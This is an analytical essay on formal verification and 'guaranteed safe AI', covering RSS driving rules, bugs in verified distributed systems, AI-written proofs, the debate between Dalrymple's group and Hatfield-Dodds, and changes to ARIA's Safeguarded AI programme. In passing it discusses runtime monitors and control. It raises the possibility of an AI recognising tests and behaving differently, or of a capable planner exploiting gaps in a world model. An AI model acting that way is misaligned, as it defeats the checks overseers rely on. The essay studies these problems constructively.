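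At 20 metres per second, with a reaction time of 1 second, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 (in metres per second squared), the required gap is 56.5 metres. If the front car can actually brake at 10, the rear car needs another 5 metres. If the road is wet and the rear car can brake only at 3, it needs another 20. The formula is correct in all three cases, but the car's safety depends on the numbers engineers put into it.

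They can't simply choose the most cautious numbers, because other drivers will cut into a gap much larger than the 40 metres that a human driver leaves at this speed by keeping the usual two seconds behind the next car. RSS therefore assumes that other road users behave reasonably, and guarantees that a self-driving car following its rules won't cause a collision. Someone else may still run into the car, but no collisions occur if all road users follow the rules.

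IEEE 2846, a standard from 2022, lists the kinds of behaviour by other road users that a safety model for automated driving has to consider, such as how hard the car in front may brake and how long a driver may take to react. It doesn't fix the values, which depend on the place and the type of road. In robust planning terms, it specifies the dimensions of the uncertainty set and leaves its size to the developer. A regulator can use the list to see what a manufacturer has assumed and compare it with traffic data, though drivers may still behave differently.

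### Where verified software fails

Safety proofs should hold up best for software, since a program is itself a formal object and its environment consists largely of other programs. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems in which several computers cooperate to store data or agree on a sequence of operations. Each system came with a machine-checked proof, but they still found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results.

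None of the bugs was in the verified protocols. Eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. For example, one system's proof assumed that the network never delivers the same message twice, but the program used a network protocol that can deliver duplicates. Three bugs were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. One of those two could make the tool report success when the prover had crashed.

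Errors in protocols are common in unverified distributed systems and hard to find by testing, so the proofs removed a real source of failures. Most of the remaining errors were at the boundary between the verified code and everything else, where the proofs relied on assumptions. That boundary is small, and Fonseca and colleagues built a testing tool for it that detected 13 of the 16 bugs. Developers can therefore use a proof to decide where to test.

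Verified software has also withstood deliberate attack. In HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, professional attackers spent a long time trying to break into real vehicles, including a crewed helicopter. According to Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the formally verified components, including the operating system core seL4, held up. But the effort such proofs require has grown quickly with program size. The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years.

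AI has sharply reduced the work that such proofs require. In OSS-Verify, which Anthropic and Theorem announced in October 2026, AI agents wrote the proofs, sometimes after fixing bugs they found. Each theorem holds only under stated conditions. A typical one shows that a single-threaded test program, built from the library for a RISC-V chip, cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a given size. It doesn't cover users who run the library in several threads, on another kind of chip or with larger inputs, or who call its functions in an order that the test program never uses. These limits are reasonable, and stating them precisely is better than leaving users to discover them. But making proofs easier to produce doesn't make it easier to find out whether users' programs stay within those limits.

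### The case for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this kind of assurance to advanced AI. Their proposal, guaranteed safe AI, has three parts. A world model describes how the AI system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that anyone can check. The AI system can be opaque, like a large neural network, because the verifier only has to assess what it does.

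Their argument begins with the limits of testing. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its precautions within a day of release. A tester who finds no failure may not have looked in the right place, and an advanced system might recognise the test and behave differently. Testing also assumes that the future will resemble the tests, which is doubtful for systems that may change the world they operate in. Other branches of engineering have moved beyond trial and error. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory helped bring the rate below 0.4% per decade.

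On this view, a proof of safety requires a world model because harm depends on what an agent's outputs do in the world. Without one, a verifier can check only which outputs follow from which inputs. The model may also be easier to examine than the agent. The rules of chess fit on a page, while a program that plays chess well is far more complicated, so it makes sense for people to audit the rules and a machine to check the moves.

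Dalrymple and colleagues say explicitly that their proposal doesn't need a complete simulation of the world, though critics sometimes assume it does. A conservative model, which allows for more than can really happen, is enough, and it can be vague and still be right. For the delivery robot, "the brakes slow the robot by at least 0.3 metres per second squared on any floor in this building" may be true even if nobody knows the friction of any of the tiles. If the engineers are unsure of the model, the guarantee can include that uncertainty as a probability of failure.

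The proof also needs to cover only a limited period. Engineers can approve an AI system for that period and withdraw it unless it passes verification again. While the system runs, a monitor compares observations with the model, and a simple backup controller takes over if they disagree. Shorter periods make the guarantee for each period stronger, but this helps only if something improves between periods. With the same uncorrected model, ten periods of ten steps are no safer than one period of a hundred steps.

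Finally, AI can do much of the work. It could write candidate models in a readable programming language, look for cases where two specifications differ, and search for proofs. Finding a proof is hard, but a program of a few hundred lines can check one, so people can accept a proof from an AI system they don't trust. This part of the case looked speculative in 2024 and now looks strong, as OSS-Verify shows, but progress on the world model is much harder to demonstrate.

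### Does the difficulty just move?

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk given in a personal capacity, Hatfield-Dodds objects most to this last part. Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a widely used software testing tool, and likes formal verification but thinks its advocates claim too much. Hatfield-Dodds argues that the three-part design hasn't solved the problem: "you've just moved it around a bit". On this view, someone still has to show that the world model matches the world closely enough, and at that point it would be better to analyse the threats directly and ask why each would or wouldn't be a problem.

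Two further objections in the talk are less damaging to this proposal. One is that large neural networks are far beyond the reach of verification tools. That is true, but the verifier in guaranteed safe AI can check a network's output without examining its internals. The other is that people will not give up general AI systems for verified software, because software can't match machine learning at what machine learning does best. A tool also becomes an agent as soon as someone puts it in a loop and asks it what to do next. This is an argument against replacing safety research with verified software, but Dalrymple and colleagues make a narrower claim. They describe a portfolio that also includes testing and interpretability.

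Other critics give examples of the world-model problem. A proof that a Mars lander's software has no internal faults doesn't cover the parachute or the terrain, which cause many lander failures. Nobody sells a self-driving car with a proof that it won't crash. Even with perfect knowledge of the laws of biology, predicting what a new virus would do to a particular person would require measurements of that person's body that no one can make.

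Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the general objection and gave three answers.

Their first answer is that the model can represent its own uncertainty, so a poor model gives a weak guarantee instead of a false one. This works for uncertainty someone has recognised, but not for an event nobody has thought of, like the open fire door.

They also argue that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, which requires good predictions, so good world models must be possible. This inference is weaker than it looks because an AI system may predict well without anyone being able to extract its predictions in a form people can audit. The system also needs to predict only the consequences of the plan it chooses, while a safety proof has to cover every plan the verifier might approve.

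The third answer is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit. This is the best of the three answers, and it applies to Hatfield-Dodds's alternative too, since a list of threats is a model of the world, usually a less precise one. But making an assumption explicit doesn't make it true, and the work of stating it precisely enough for a proof could have gone into testing it.

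Supporters of the approach have since published a longer reply, which relies mainly on the difference between being sound and being precise. A model that places a temperature below 50 degrees is sound if the temperature is 20, and it may be all that a safety proof needs. For the virus, they suggest it could be enough to check whether any of its proteins can get it into a human cell, without simulating a human body. Because it errs on the side of caution, the check would also reject some useful gene therapies. They accept that the approach suits fields with well-established science, such as electrical grids, much better than conversation with a chatbot.

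The guarantee was always conditional, and a monitor checks the condition, so it is unfair of some critics to regard the plans for monitoring as an admission that there is no guarantee. A better criticism is that supporters say the approach is important because of general-purpose AI, but argue that it is feasible by citing narrow, well-understood systems. Success with those systems doesn't show that the approach would work for general-purpose AI.

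### Narrow claims and wide ones

Most of this disagreement is about whether a model can be good enough for one narrow safety claim without being accurate about everything else. In some cases it clearly can. The equations behind the ACAS X proofs leave out the weather, the passengers and the design of the engines, which doesn't matter as long as the aircraft still accelerate within the stated limits. A model has to include every real behaviour that could make the claim false, but it can be vague or even wrong about the rest.

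Problems arise when people treat a proof of the narrow claim as proof of a wider one. Suppose the building's manager installs a steel gate at the stairwell, with an opening narrower than the delivery robot. A proof that the robot will never pass through the gate depends on the robot's width, the width of the opening and the strength of the steel. Floor wax, sensor errors and the robot's objective don't affect it, so it is about as reliable as a proof about a physical object can be. But the manager wanted to keep the robot from falling down the stairs, which it can also reach through the fire door. Proving that it won't fall requires knowing every route to the stairs.

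DNA synthesis shows the same pattern at higher stakes, and both sides use it as an example. Hatfield-Dodds considers it wildly beyond the state of the art to prove that a machine's DNA is safe for humans, since biologists don't yet know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. Dalrymple and colleagues count machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens as one of the easier applications. Proving this requires a list of forbidden sequences and a model of the machine, but no theory of disease. Their paper also describes an AI system that would verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful use is below a limit. That requires a model of how molecules cause disease, so Hatfield-Dodds's objection applies in full. The supporters' test for entry into human cells falls between these two. It would be sound for viruses that have to enter human cells to do harm, but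 a sequence that codes for a toxin poses a different danger.

Critics and supporters can both be right, because they are making different claims. A machine that nobody can log in to without the correct credentials is a realistic goal, and so is a remote switch that provably turns off a chip. Guaranteeing that no human comes to harm is not realistic at present, because nobody has a conservative model of how people come to harm that still permits an AI system to do anything useful. The applications that Dalrymple and colleagues outline range from translating computer code to stabilising the climate, and the gap between proving a specific property and proving that nobody will be harmed is far larger for the climate than for code.

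An advanced AI system could make the gap between the model and the world more dangerous, because a capable planner may find whatever the model omits. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs took as given. They propose verifying the hardware too, building up from simple sensors and memory chips. This would block some attacks but add new assumptions about materials and manufacturing. A narrow guarantee that forces an attacker to tamper with hardware is still useful, and several such guarantees together may protect a system better than one ambitious guarantee that rests on a doubtful model.

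### How the ARIA programme changed

The largest attempt to put guaranteed safe AI into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple designed it and was its first director. ARIA originally planned for a secure facility to contain a frontier AI system and use it to produce narrower AI applications with mathematical guarantees. One part of the programme would develop software tools for models and proofs, another would test the method on critical infrastructure, and a single organisation would receive £18 million to develop the machine learning.

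ARIA cancelled the £18 million award in November 2025, shortly before applications closed, and moved the money to the tools. In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the last four or five frontier models had all been more capable than expected. Many of the abilities the award was meant to produce seemed likely to arrive soon without it. Dalrymple already thought the programme would probably select no one, and when a colleague suggested stopping the selection at once, the agency's leadership agreed. The programme had planned to use the tools to provide assurance for the control of physical systems. It added the verification of software and hardware, and systems of several AI agents whose work people can audit.

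ARIA then dropped a planned second round of funding for projects on computer-controlled physical systems, which was meant to show that AI could be useful under quantitative guarantees and without giving people open access to a general-purpose system. The agency explains on its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, that progress in AI had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk models might not become openly available. It turned to cybersecurity, where it considers the need most acute and urgent, and has since put £22 million into eight projects, including work on containing AI agents and on protecting code in Android phones. Existing projects on physical systems continue to their planned end. One team, for example, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described.

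Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as director, adds a political reason in the revised thesis of May 2026. The first version was based on the hope of an international consensus that powerful AI should act only through a verified gatekeeper. Such a consensus now seems unlikely to come in time, so the programme aims to make society more resilient instead. Dalrymple also pointed out that results come faster in information technology, which matters more if AI will soon change society.

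None of these reasons is that the theory failed, and ARIA states that its conviction in the programme's vision is unchanged, so the move is not a concession to the critics. But it does limit what the programme can show, because software is the area where the environment is easiest to describe. Success there would be good evidence about the cost and scale of proofs but only weak evidence about world models of physical and social systems. Ammann hopes to return to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools mature, and leaves open whether there will be another call for applications in 2027, the programme's final year.

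In the revised thesis, Ammann also makes a point close to the critics' view. As AI takes over the search for proofs, Ammann expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to understand and audit carefully. Part of the programme therefore develops ways for people to do this, including software that looks for edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. For models in fields such as epidemiology and economics, where the causes are uncertain, Ammann suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. Smith proposed much the same change of vocabulary for all programs in 1985.
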